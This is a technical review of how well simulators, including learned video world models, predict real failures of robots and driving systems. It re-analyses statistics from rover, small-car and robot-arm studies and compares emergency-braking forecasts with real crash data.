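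The real runs varied partly because the researchers could not trigger the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To see how much of the gap between simulation and reality this explained, they simulated four of the real runs five more times each, using the dummy's actual timing. The worst mismatch between a real drive and its simulated copies averaged 5 to 11, on a scale where one unit is a metre or a second. Repeated simulations of the same case differed by only 1 to 4. The mismatch was largest for the run that ended in a collision.

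Fremont and colleagues also replayed the logs to find out why the car had come too close. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding and trying to go first, and in the fifth it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The paper gives no such breakdown for the simulated failures, so we know that the same scenes were dangerous in both settings, but not whether the software made the same mistakes. The mistakes would need to be the same for an engineer to fix them in simulation.

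The track tests included only 15 runs of cases that had looked safe in simulation, too few to show whether the simulator caught most of the danger. Five of the six unsafe runs came from F1 and F2, but the researchers gave a third of their track runs to simulated failures, which were only 2% of the cases they had simulated. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, 62.5% of the simulated failures and one in 15 of the others would be unsafe in reality. The unsafe simulated failures would then be 1.25% of all cases and the other unsafe cases 6.5%, so most of the danger would lie in cases that had looked safe. One in 15 is probably too high, because ten of those 15 runs were of marginal cases. The interval around it reaches down to 0.2%, and at that rate most of the danger would lie in the simulated failures.

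### A rover with noise in its camera images

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) reports a larger comparison using a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around a taped track using camera images. The researchers' program searched for patterns of image noise, made of up to ten small circles, that changed the network's steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. They ran 600 of these patterns in simulation and picked 60 for the real rover: 30 that had made the simulated rover leave the track and 30 that had not.

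Each pattern got one real run and two simulated ones. The researchers compared both simulated runs with the real one, which gives 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

Three rates summarise the table. Precision, the share of simulated failures that also occurred in the real runs, is 58 / 61, or 0.95. Recall, the share of real failures that also occurred in simulation, is 58 / 86, or 0.67. The false-positive rate, the share of runs that were safe in reality but failed in simulation, is 3 / 34, or 0.09.

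A simulated failure was therefore almost always a real one, but a simulated pass was weak evidence of a real pass, since the real rover left the track in 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulated rover passed (47%). The 120 comparisons contain only 60 real runs, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 120 independent comparisons. Treating the simulated failures and the simulated passes as about 30 independent patterns each gives 95% intervals of roughly 83% to nearly 100% for precision (the share of simulated failures that were real) and 28% to 66% for the share of simulated passes that failed on the real rover.

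Precision was also easy to achieve in this experiment. The real rover left the track with 43 of the 60 patterns (72%), so a simulator that predicted failure for every pattern would have had a precision of 0.72 and perfect recall.

The bigger problem is that the two tracks had different shapes. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, and the real one was a U with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different layouts to test whether their noise patterns worked on more than one. They suggest that sensor noise, friction or lighting may explain the 28 misses. The tighter turns could explain many of them just as well, because they leave a rover with disturbed steering less room to recover. The definition of failure also differed. The simulated rover failed when its centre strayed too far from the middle of the road, while the real rover failed only when both front wheels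 crossed the line and the line disappeared from the camera's view. The 47% therefore mixes simulator errors with the effect of a harder course, and rerunning the tests on a simulated U-shaped track would separate the two with little effort.

The researchers also asked whether the simulator ranked failures by severity, which they measured as the time until the rover left the track. For the 27 patterns that caused failures in both settings, they report a correlation of 0.617 between simulated and real failure times, with a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That p-value is what 58 independent pairs would give, but the pairs were not independent because each real run appears twice. With 27 distinct patterns, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.0006 and a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.81.

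So the association is probably real, but it is weaker evidence than the paper implies. The researchers picked the patterns that gave the ten fastest simulated failures, ten in the middle and the ten slowest. Including both extremes tends to raise a correlation, and may have done so here. An early failure is also not necessarily a worse one, because the harm a rover does after leaving its track depends on its speed and on what it hits.

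### What happens to precision when failures are rare

A precision of 0.95 would be excellent in a safety test, but it does not carry over to rarer failures. If f is the share of scenes in which the real robot fails, then

precision = (recall × f) / (recall × f + false-positive rate × (1 − f)).

If the real robot fails in one in 1,000 scenes, then 100,000 scenes would include 100 real failures, and a simulator with the rover study's recall would show 67 of them. At that study's false-positive rate, about 8,800 of the 99,900 safe scenes would also fail in simulation. Only 67 of the nearly 8,900 simulated failures would be real, a precision of about 0.8%.

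| Real failure rate | Simulated failures that are real | Simulated passes that fail in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (as in the rover study) | 95% | 47% |
| 10% | 46% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

The simulator is equally good in every row, and in each it misses a third of the failures. The last column looks reassuring at the bottom only because failures are rare to begin with.

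Simulation would still be worth using at a precision of 0.8%. An engineer would have to repeat about 130 simulated failures to find a real one, instead of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. On Fremont and colleagues' track, where each run took 10 to 15 minutes, testing would take about 28 hours instead of 210. But the engineer could no longer treat a simulated failure as a fault in the robot without checking it.

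The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,500 for precision to reach even 50% at this failure rate. Demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 4,400 real scenes in which the robot was safe and the simulator raised no false alarm. In the rover study, the real rover stayed on the track with 17 patterns. The simulator's false-positive rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%, and the range may be wider once we allow for the repeated runs. Even a 2% rate would give a precision of only about 3%.

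The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as failures become rarer, and they may well not. The false-positive rate could fall. Every pattern in the rover study came from a search for noise that disrupts steering, so even the patterns that left the real rover on the track may have nearly thrown it off. In an ordinary scene, with nothing disturbing the camera, a simulated robot should rarely fail for no reason. But simulator faults limit how low the rate can go. In the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined, physics glitches occurred in 1% to 4% of simulated rollouts.

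Recall seems more likely to get worse. A common failure usually has a simple cause, such as a steering network that is sensitive to noise, and a simulator that runs the same network has a fair chance of reproducing it. Rare failures more often depend on something unusual in the robot's surroundings, like the mirrors in Gervet and colleagues' homes, and a simulator that leaves it out has a recall of zero for the failures it causes.

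Recall and the false-positive rate also depend on which scenes the researchers repeat, so neither is a fixed property of the simulator. Sohail and colleagues repeated equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, but about 70% of their patterns had caused simulated failures. Reweighting the results to that mix raises recall from 0.67 to about 0.82 and the false-positive rate from 0.09 to about 0.18. At a real failure rate of one in 1,000, either pair of rates still gives a precision below 1%.

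### Different disturbances, different errors

An older experiment with small cars shows how much these errors depend on what disturbs the vehicle. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale vehicle that steers by camera, with a simulated version on a simulated copy of its track. They tested three steering networks with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and altered contrast, at five strengths each. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern computed to mislead each network. Each test was one lap, and they ran 642 tests in total across the real and simulated tracks.

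With corrupted images, the simulated cars left the track in 197 of 285 laps (69%), close to the real cars' 206 (72%). But the simulated cars recovered and finished the lap more often, so the simulator underestimated the worse outcome by a much wider margin. Its cars left the track without recovering in 152 laps (53%), compared with 191 (67%) for the real cars.

The simulator also overestimated the cars' performance in some tests and underestimated it in others. When the researchers changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated cars completed 18 of 45 laps cleanly and the real cars only 7. When they reduced the image resolution, the real cars did slightly better, with 35 clean laps to 30. Under adversarial attack the real cars did much better, failing 22 of 36 laps while the simulated cars failed 32. The researchers attribute the difference under attack to noise in real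 images, which disrupts the carefully computed attack pattern.

Real cars failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated cars had passed (29%), so the simulator gave false confidence in those cases. To predict which passes would fail, Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain the steering network was during the simulated lap. They ran the network many times on each image, randomly switching off parts of the network, and measured how much its answers varied. Real-car tests of only the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures. This is a promising way to choose which simulated passes to check, but it needs a test on new data because the researchers settled on uncertainty after two other measurements had proved useless.

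The researchers trained one network on simulated images for the digital car and another on real images for the physical car. The networks had the same architecture but different policies, so some of the disagreement in all these comparisons may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) avoided that problem by driving a similar small car with the same software in both settings, past obstacles in matching positions. One driving system was end-to-end and steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles from depth readings, planning a path and following it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

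| Scene | System | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

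The real car failed 7 of 29 runs (24%) and the simulated car failed 5 of 29 (17%). The simulator's overall failure rate was only slightly too low, but the two cars never failed in the same combination of scene and system. Six combinations are too few to say how often this happens.

The last column comes from mixed reality, a method in which a real car drives around a real room while software draws virtual obstacles into its camera images or depth readings. This method reproduced the number of real failures in every row. When the researchers fed the real car entirely simulated sensor data, the end-to-end system again failed all five runs with hard obstacles, so the problem was in the car's sensor data, not its motion. The modular system passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation when it was given the obstacles' true positions, which supports the same explanation for that system.

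Mixed reality is attractive for safety tests because hitting a virtual obstacle does no damage. But it still needs a real vehicle driving in real time, so it cannot supply the many thousands of runs needed to study rare failures. It would also miss failures caused by the obstacle itself, such as a real depth sensor misreading a reflective surface, unless the software that draws the obstacle imitates that effect.

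### Checking one simulator against another

If false alarms come from quirks of one simulator, a second simulator might filter them out. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) ran three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions, on generated roads in two general-purpose driving simulators. They grouped similar roads and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group, so the combined prediction was high only when the car failed in both.

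The combined prediction correlated more strongly with the reference results than either simulator alone did in four of six cases. In the best of these, the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.71. But the reference was a third simulator, a digital copy of the Donkey Car that stood in for the physical vehicle, so the result shows only that two simulators can predict another simulator somewhat better than one can. All three might still have the same flaws, such as images that are too clean. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) extends this idea by searching directly for scenes in which several simulators agree on a failure, and by training classifiers to predict where they will disagree.

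Requiring simulators to agree also means missing more real failures. If two simulators each had the rover study's recall and false-positive rate and made their errors independently, counting only failures that appear in both would lower recall from 67% to 45%. It would also cut the false-positive rate from 8.8% to 0.8% and, at a real failure rate of one in 1,000, raise precision from 0.8% to 5.5%. Counting a failure in either simulator would raise recall to 89% but cause false alarms in 17% of safe scenes. Developers should therefore require agreement if they want a short list of faults to fix, but worry about a failure in either simulator if they want to know whether a robot is safe. Real simulators probably make many of the same errors, so both gains would be smaller.

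### Failures that engineers recognised

Companies that test robots in simulation and then deploy them must have far more evidence on this question than academic laboratories, but they seldom publish it. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) reports some from ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes a four-legged inspection robot called ANYmal. The researchers' program, Surrealist, starts from a simple simulated scene, such as a corridor, then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible.

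In a pilot study, one experimental navigation program completed 40% of 429 scenes generated in this way. In another 42%, a safety function stopped the robot because it was about to hit something. The program did well in wide gaps but struggled with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, which it either entered too aggressively or did not enter at all. A newer program completed 71% of the same scenes, with safety stops in 8%.

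ANYbotics then used Surrealist for six months on its own software. The results are confidential, so the researchers surveyed eight of the company's engineers. The engineers said the simulated failures matched ones they had seen on real robots, and one wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist". Half had no concern about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half had slight concern. Those who saw a problem mentioned sensor noise, moving objects and the simple shapes of the simulated obstacles.

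This testimony is useful evidence of mode transfer because these people know how the real robot fails, but it is easy to overrate. Only three of the eight had used the tool themselves or used it regularly, and all of them had watched a video about the project before answering. People also remember matches more readily than failures that never appeared in simulation. The paper reports that field tests of the company's current software revealed two new types of failure, and that the engineers then asked for simulated scenes to reproduce them. Khatiri and colleagues give no count of real failures, so recall cannot be calculated.

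The engineers probably know most about frequent failures, such as a robot getting stuck in a narrow gap, which appear within days of testing. They may not yet have seen a failure that happens once in several thousand missions, in which case they could not have recognised it in a simulator.

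## Simulators learned from video: can they predict failures they have rarely seen?

A conventional simulator can reproduce a failure only if someone has programmed its cause, and nobody had done that for the mirrors and televisions that misled the robots in Gervet and colleagues' tests in real homes. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings of robots to predict the next camera images from past images and the robot's actions, so nobody has to program each cause. If the recordings include a mirror, the network can in principle learn how it appears on camera. Whether the network learns what happens when a grasp fails depends on how often grasps failed in the recordings.

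*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed et al., 2026) describes one such design. An encoder compresses each image into a small grid of numbers. A second network uses the last few grids and the robot's actions to turn a grid of random noise into a prediction of the next grid. A decoder converts the prediction into an image, the policy chooses its next action based on that image, and the cycle repeats. The program never calculates mass, friction or contact force, and is trained only to bring its predictions closer to what the camera recorded next.

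ManiGuard's monitor reads exact positions and contacts from its simulator. Safety is harder to measure in a world model like this one because it produces only video, so a person or another AI model has to judge what happened. Excessive force shows in the video only if something visibly moves or breaks.

### Why a failing grasp may hold in the prediction

Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations. If a mug rises every time the gripper closes around it, a network can fit the recordings by predicting that mugs always rise, without learning how the outcome depends on where the fingers are.

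Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple version of this. Suppose the data contain only one action, a(x), for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a), we can define another predictor that ignores the action it is given:

h(x) = f(x, a(x)).

The two make identical predictions on every training example, so they fit the data equally well. They differ only on actions nobody recorded, and a new policy's mistakes are likely to be among those actions. The proof doesn't show that real networks ignore actions, since a network can also learn from similar situations.

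Experiments suggest that these simulators do miss failures. Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a published model that also scores how well a task will go. On one set of simulated tasks, its average score was 0.603 for action sequences that succeeded and 0.601 for altered versions that failed. They then adapted another model, Ctrl-World, to a real robot arm using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 action sequences that had failed on the arm, the predicted ending was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure exaggerates the problem somewhat. In a later set of 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, while human raters judged 8 to be successes.

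In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions in seven world models and compared the predicted videos with what really happened, including empty grasps, drops and spills. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the gripper in the predicted video picked it up. They found that a model could reproduce the arm's motion accurately and still be wrong about what happened to the object.

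World models can also wrongly predict that objects will stay where they are. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated clips, about half of which involved failed grasps. The best model's error in object position was only 10.4% lower than the error from repeating the first frame, and two models did worse than the repeated frame. This may matter more for safety than false successes, because a model that keeps objects still could correctly predict that a grasp will miss, but not that the gripper will knock over a nearby glass.

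### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared a world model with more than 1,600 real trials at Google DeepMind. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see, given the starting images and the robot's commanded poses. They ran versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in this simulator for eight seconds at a time, and people scored each video as a success or a failure. Across eight versions and 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but gave lower success rates than the real trials.

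The researchers then tested changed conditions. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built matching real scenes. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these kinds of change was 0.86, and MMRV was 0.06. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success most, but its predicted success rates were again too low.

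A correlation of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests on only four kinds of change. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed values would give a correlation at least that high 7% of the time. The comparison also covers only one policy under different conditions, so it doesn't show how well the simulator ranks policies. The researchers tested that separately with five versions of the policy and found strong agreement for backgrounds and soft toys. Unfamiliar objects were harder to judge because every version did badly with them.

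The researchers also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. An AI model helped select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

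This is good evidence of mode transfer, and the method suits hazards that would be dangerous to stage with a real person. But Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many scenes they tried, how often the robot behaved unsafely, or whether any simulated hazard failed to recur on the real robot. They also don't report real tests of scenes that looked safe in simulation. Precision, recall and the violation rate are therefore unknown.

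Both examples also depend on where the robot decides to move, which a world model can show without simulating contact accurately. The model doesn't have to show the laptop's screen cracking for a viewer to see that the robot shouldn't have closed it. A drop or a spill is a harder test because it depends on contact, and the researchers say that contact with small objects remains difficult for their model. In one of their videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

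### Errors in both directions

Wang and colleagues' simulator tended to score policies slightly too high, the opposite of the Veo simulator's error. They trained it on about 600 recordings per task of free play with the objects, then ran four types of policy, at different stages of training, from 20 matched starting positions per task. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks. The upward bias appeared on mug grasping, rope routing and sweeping up small pieces, but not on pushing a T-shaped block.

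So no general rule converts a world model's success rate into a real one. Knowing whether the simulated rate is too high or too low also tells us little about harm. It could be too low because objects vanish from the video, which is harmless, or because the simulated robot drops them too often. Wang and colleagues scored only progress on the task, such as how many clips the rope went through, and took their starting positions from the range the simulator had been trained on. Their results are encouraging for choosing between policies on familiar tasks, but the study didn't test unusual situations or safety.

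*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same policies fail in seven world models and in a reference environment, usually a physics simulator. Experts sorted the failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as missing a grasp or dropping something. They also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. The table gives average correlations across five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator.

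| Compared with the reference runs | Success | Execution errors | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of reference runs | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DreamDojo | -0.31 | -0.31 | -0.12 |

DW05 was the best of the seven models at predicting success, but its predictions were almost no help in identifying where in a task each policy would fail. Chance can't explain this, because a second set of reference runs agreed closely with the first. The predicted rates of planning and execution errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 6 points between the two sets of reference runs.

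The models also missed sudden drops in reliability. Turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success in the physics simulator from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. In 95% of comparisons of this kind, the world models understated the change. But Zhang and colleagues had deliberately chosen pairs of conditions with large differences, so even random errors would mostly have been understatements. Including pairs where success barely changed would have shown whether the models also predict drops that don't occur.

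For a real humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes, six world models' predicted rates of the two error types were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average. The robot failed between 22% and 72% of the time, depending on the policy and task, so the predictions were this inaccurate even for common failures. The study also didn't measure harm separately. A dropped object and a harmless missed grasp both count as execution errors, and the AI judges' instructions include "Do not assess whether the execution procedure was proper."

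### Predicting failure from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboART, which estimates how much a change in the surroundings will hurt a policy's performance by checking how unfamiliar the changed scene is to the policy. It does this without simulating the robot's movements.

The researchers start with photographs from the beginning of ordinary attempts and use an image generator to make one change, such as adding a person or turning the table blue. For each photograph, the generator makes four versions, and another AI model picks the best or rejects them all. The researchers feed the edited images to the policy and record the policy's internal representation of each one, which is a long list of numbers. An image's anomaly score is its average distance from the most similar training images in that representation.

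To turn scores into a predicted success rate, they need a threshold. Both of their policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts, so they set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images as anomalous, using a method called conformal prediction that adjusts for the limited number of images. Then

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold.

If 90 of 100 images with a raised table scored above the threshold, for example, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

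The researchers tested two grasping policies under twelve changes in lighting, table colour, table height and nearby objects or people. They made at least 20 real attempts with each policy under each change, for a total of more than 500.

| | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in the predicted success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

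Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure, so the errors in predicted failure rates are the same size as the errors in predicted success rates. An error of 19 points is about twice what chance would produce with 20 trials, although Majumdar and colleagues suggest the two are roughly equal. If the method were otherwise perfect, 20 real attempts and 100 edited images would give an average error of about 10 points at a true success rate of 50%, where chance matters most. The 10-point result is therefore as good as this experiment could show, but the 19-point result includes some error beyond chance.

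RoboART is useful for finding weaknesses. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce the hybrid policy's performance far more than having a person stand nearby. When the researchers retrained that policy with extra demonstrations from the three conditions RoboART predicted would be worst, its success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

But the method predicts only loss of performance, not safety harm. With a person close to the table, the hybrid policy succeeded about as often as before. This counts as a good result, even though the study didn't report whether the arm came near the person. An unfamiliar image might make one policy freeze and another sweep its arm across the table, but the anomaly score doesn't distinguish between these responses. The method also can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

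### Training on failures

Researchers have started adding failures to the training data, since a lack of them seems to cause much of the trouble. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, altered the actions partway through, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing too early, and ran the altered versions. They then trained the world model on both the failures and the attempts that still succeeded. On a real arm, this model made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failing actions, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained only on successes.

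A model can also score fewer failures as successes by predicting failure more often for everything. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but also 99.4% of successes as failures. On the real arm, the model did get better at distinguishing failures from successes. Its predictions for failing actions changed much more than those for successful ones. The researchers didn't test whether it also ranked policies better.

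In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried this on a larger scale with WorldReforge. They shifted, rotated or mistimed simulated grasps to produce about 62,000 recordings, more than 13,000 of which involved failures. They then trained three world models on a selection in which 45% of the clips were failure-related. They also added two training objectives, one giving more weight to the area around the object and the other tracking points on its surface.

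| Prediction | Object position error before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first frame | 9.38 pixels | — |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 6.51 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 7.12 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 11.62 |

Cosmos3 Nano's error fell by 28%, mostly because of the new data rather than the extra objectives. It improved less on failure-related clips (21%) than on the others (37%), so failures were still harder to predict. DreamDojo became worse at predicting where objects would go, even though its images improved.

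These numbers measure how well a model predicts images and motion, not how often a policy will fail. On 100 real videos of failed grasps, the researchers tested only image quality, and Cosmos3 Nano's images became modestly more accurate. A model with a small average error can still predict the wrong outcome, because a few pixels may separate a cup that wobbles from one that falls. The models also followed recorded actions for just 16 frames. To predict a failure rate, a model has to respond to a policy that reacts to the model's earlier predictions, so errors can build up over a whole task.

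Adding failures to the training data could make the predicted failure rate less accurate. Suppose one mug in 100 slips because its handle is damp in a way the camera can't show. A model trained only on successful grasps would never predict a slip. But if slips made up 45% of the training examples that looked like this one, a model that fitted them perfectly would predict a slip 45% of the time. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how much they had over-represented slips, but they would need to know how often mugs really slip.

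Recording ordinary robot use would keep failures at their natural rate but might capture no rare ones. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 55% chance of never appearing in 600 recordings, the number Wang and colleagues used for each task.

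## Road vehicles: comparing simulated crash rates with crashes that happened

A few hundred recordings will often miss a harm that happens once in 1,000 attempts, but road vehicles travel so far that much rarer events are recorded. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives rough figures of one life-threatening crash for every 10 million miles that people drive and one death for every 100 million. A truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year, so 1,000 trucks with the same death rate would average at most about one death a year. No robot laboratory could run a test that long, but police forces and insurers collect records of such crashes from whole countries.

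Researchers could use these records to test simulation directly, by comparing forecasts of how many crashes a safety system will prevent with crash counts after cars with the system are sold. Nobody appears to have published a simulated forecast made in advance alongside the later outcome for the same system and the same kinds of crash, so any comparison has to use figures that measure somewhat different things.

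### Emergency braking: forecasts and outcomes

Automatic emergency braking uses a radar, laser or camera to watch the vehicle ahead, and brakes if a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted. Kusano and Gabler (2012), in *Safety Benefits of Forward Collision Warning, Brake Assist, and Autonomous Braking Systems*, made the clearest simulated forecast. They simulated 1,396 real rear-end crashes, a sample representing 1.1 million in the United States, as if the striking car had carried such a system. Because drivers respond to a warning at different speeds, or not at all, the simulation assigned probabilities to their reactions.

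Five years later, Cicchino compared crash rates for vehicles with and without these systems. *Advanced driver assistance*, a summary by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives her results.

| System | Rear-end crashes prevented, simulated | Reduction in rear-end crashes, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 3.2% | 27% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 7.7% | 50% |

The simulation ranked the two systems correctly, but the observed reductions were six to eight times as large as predicted. The observed 50% reduction is probably not due to chance, since US DOT's *Large-Scale Analysis Using Data from 13 States* (2023) gives 49% for cars of model years 2015 to 2020. The error looks smaller when stated as the share of crashes that remain, which was 92% in the forecast and 50% on the road. A developer needs to compare remaining crashes to judge how dangerous a car will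 be, and reductions to decide whether to install the brakes.

Part of the gap may come from how people count crashes. If the brakes cut an impact from 30 km/h to 5 km/h, the simulation records a milder crash, but on a real road the drivers may leave without calling the police. The crash is then missing from the records, and the system appears to have prevented it. The simulated system was also a generic example, not one of the production systems that Cicchino studied. And a re-run starts when a crash is already about to happen, so it can't show whether drivers learn from repeated warnings to keep a longer distance.

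The same simulation's forecast was more accurate for injuries. Kusano and Gabler forecast 29% to 50% fewer moderately to fatally injured drivers among those wearing seat belts. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reports a 42% drop in rear-end crashes with injuries for warning plus automatic braking. This match might be a coincidence, because the second figure also includes minor injuries and people in the other car. But counting injuries plausibly reduces the problem of minor collisions that go unreported.

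### City Safety, where one assumption decided the forecast

Volvo's City Safety, a low-speed braking system launched in 2008, comes closest to a forecast and outcome for one named product. The forecast was simple arithmetic on insurance claims and not a simulation. Avery and Weekes, in *Autonomous Braking Systems and Their Potential Effect on Whiplash Injury Reduction*, started from 702,000 rear-end claims a year in the UK. They assumed that half of the drivers hadn't braked and that 75% of those crashes happened below 30 km/h, the system's upper limit. This gave

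702,000 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 263,250 crashes prevented,

or 37.5% of rear-end claims and just under 10% of all crash claims.

*City Safety*, by Distner, Bengtsson and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the forecast, which assumed that only 30% of drivers hadn't braked. That lowers the result to 157,950, or 22.5% of rear-end claims. Both versions count every crash below 30 km/h as prevented. But Distner and colleagues, who worked at Volvo, wrote that their own product could avoid a collision completely only if the two cars' speeds differed by less than 15 km/h.

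In *AEB Real World Validation Using UK Motor Insurance Claims Data*, Doyle, Edwards and Avery later compared claims for the Volvo XC60, which had City Safety as standard, with claims for similar cars without it. They also reviewed earlier field studies. The table adds the US result from IIHS.

| Country | What the researchers counted | Reduction with City Safety |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Damage claims by other parties, all crash types | 8% (95% interval 1% to 14%) |
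| UK | Injury claims by other parties, all crash types | 21% (8% to 32%) |
| Sweden | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | 23% or 30%, depending on the comparison cars |
| Germany | Insurance claims | No clear effect |
| United States | Police-reported rear-end crashes | 41% |

The UK damage result fits both forecasts, about 6% and about 10% of all claims, equally well. The Swedish and US results span nearly the same range as the two forecasts of 22.5% and 37.5%. So the forecasts were at least reasonable, but the field data can't show which assumption about drivers was right.

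The injury forecast was probably too high. Avery and Weekes expected the system to prevent 151,848 of 432,000 yearly whiplash claims, or 35%, which is above the UK interval for injury claims. Their calculation seems to leave out the speed limit. Multiplying by the same 75% as before would give 26%, which is inside the interval, though whiplash claims and injury claims by other parties are not quite the same group.

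The UK study recorded only 177 injury claims in 26,715 insured vehicle-years of XC60 driving, or about one per 150 vehicle-years. Although the data came from insurers with nearly 60% of the UK market, there were just enough claims for this one model to show that injuries fell, and the interval still runs from a small effect to a large one. The researchers also couldn't adjust for the drivers' ages or mileage.

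### Why other comparisons don't settle it

Mercedes has published both simulated and field evidence. In *Methods for analyzing the efficiency of primary safety measures*, Schittenhelm, Bakker and colleagues used simulation to re-run 839 reconstructed German rear-end crashes with the company's radar cruise control and brake assistance. They kept each driver's behaviour unchanged from the real crash and ignored any reaction to warnings, so that the forecast would err towards understating the systems' benefit.

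US DOT's *Forward collision warning systems with adaptive braking and anticipatory collision safety features* (2016) summarises other tests of Mercedes systems. In a driving simulator, 110 ordinary drivers faced situations that often end in a rear-end crash. Those with the warning and radar-assisted brakes crashed 75% less often than those with conventional brake assistance. Among S-Class cars on German roads, those with a similar package needed 5% fewer front-bumper repairs and 22% fewer repairs deep in the car's front structure. Both results can be true because the simulator put every driver in an emergency, while real bumper repairs include car-park scrapes that the system could not prevent. A 75% reduction in crashes during staged emergencies is therefore a poor guide to the reduction in all damage unless someone knows what share of the damage begins with such emergencies.

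Toyota checked its forecasting tool against electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and whose effect was already known. In *Development of a safety impact estimation tool for advanced safety technologies*, Aoki, Aga and colleagues sorted US crashes into 98 patterns and estimated how many stability control would have prevented. Their estimate didn't differ significantly from one based on crash records. This is the right kind of check, but they say it is rare because collecting enough field data can take more than ten years. However, they made their estimate after the field result was known, and the lack of a significant difference may only mean that both estimates are imprecise.

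In August 2026, Germany's insurers published newer data in UDV's *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, which covers crashes with injuries and at least €15,000 in costs. Collisions with a moving or waiting vehicle ahead made up a quarter of crashes among cars without automatic braking and 12.5% among cars with it. If the system affects no other type of crash, this implies about 57% fewer such collisions (95% interval roughly 31% to 73%). That is close to Cicchino's 50%, although the method doesn't use mileage.

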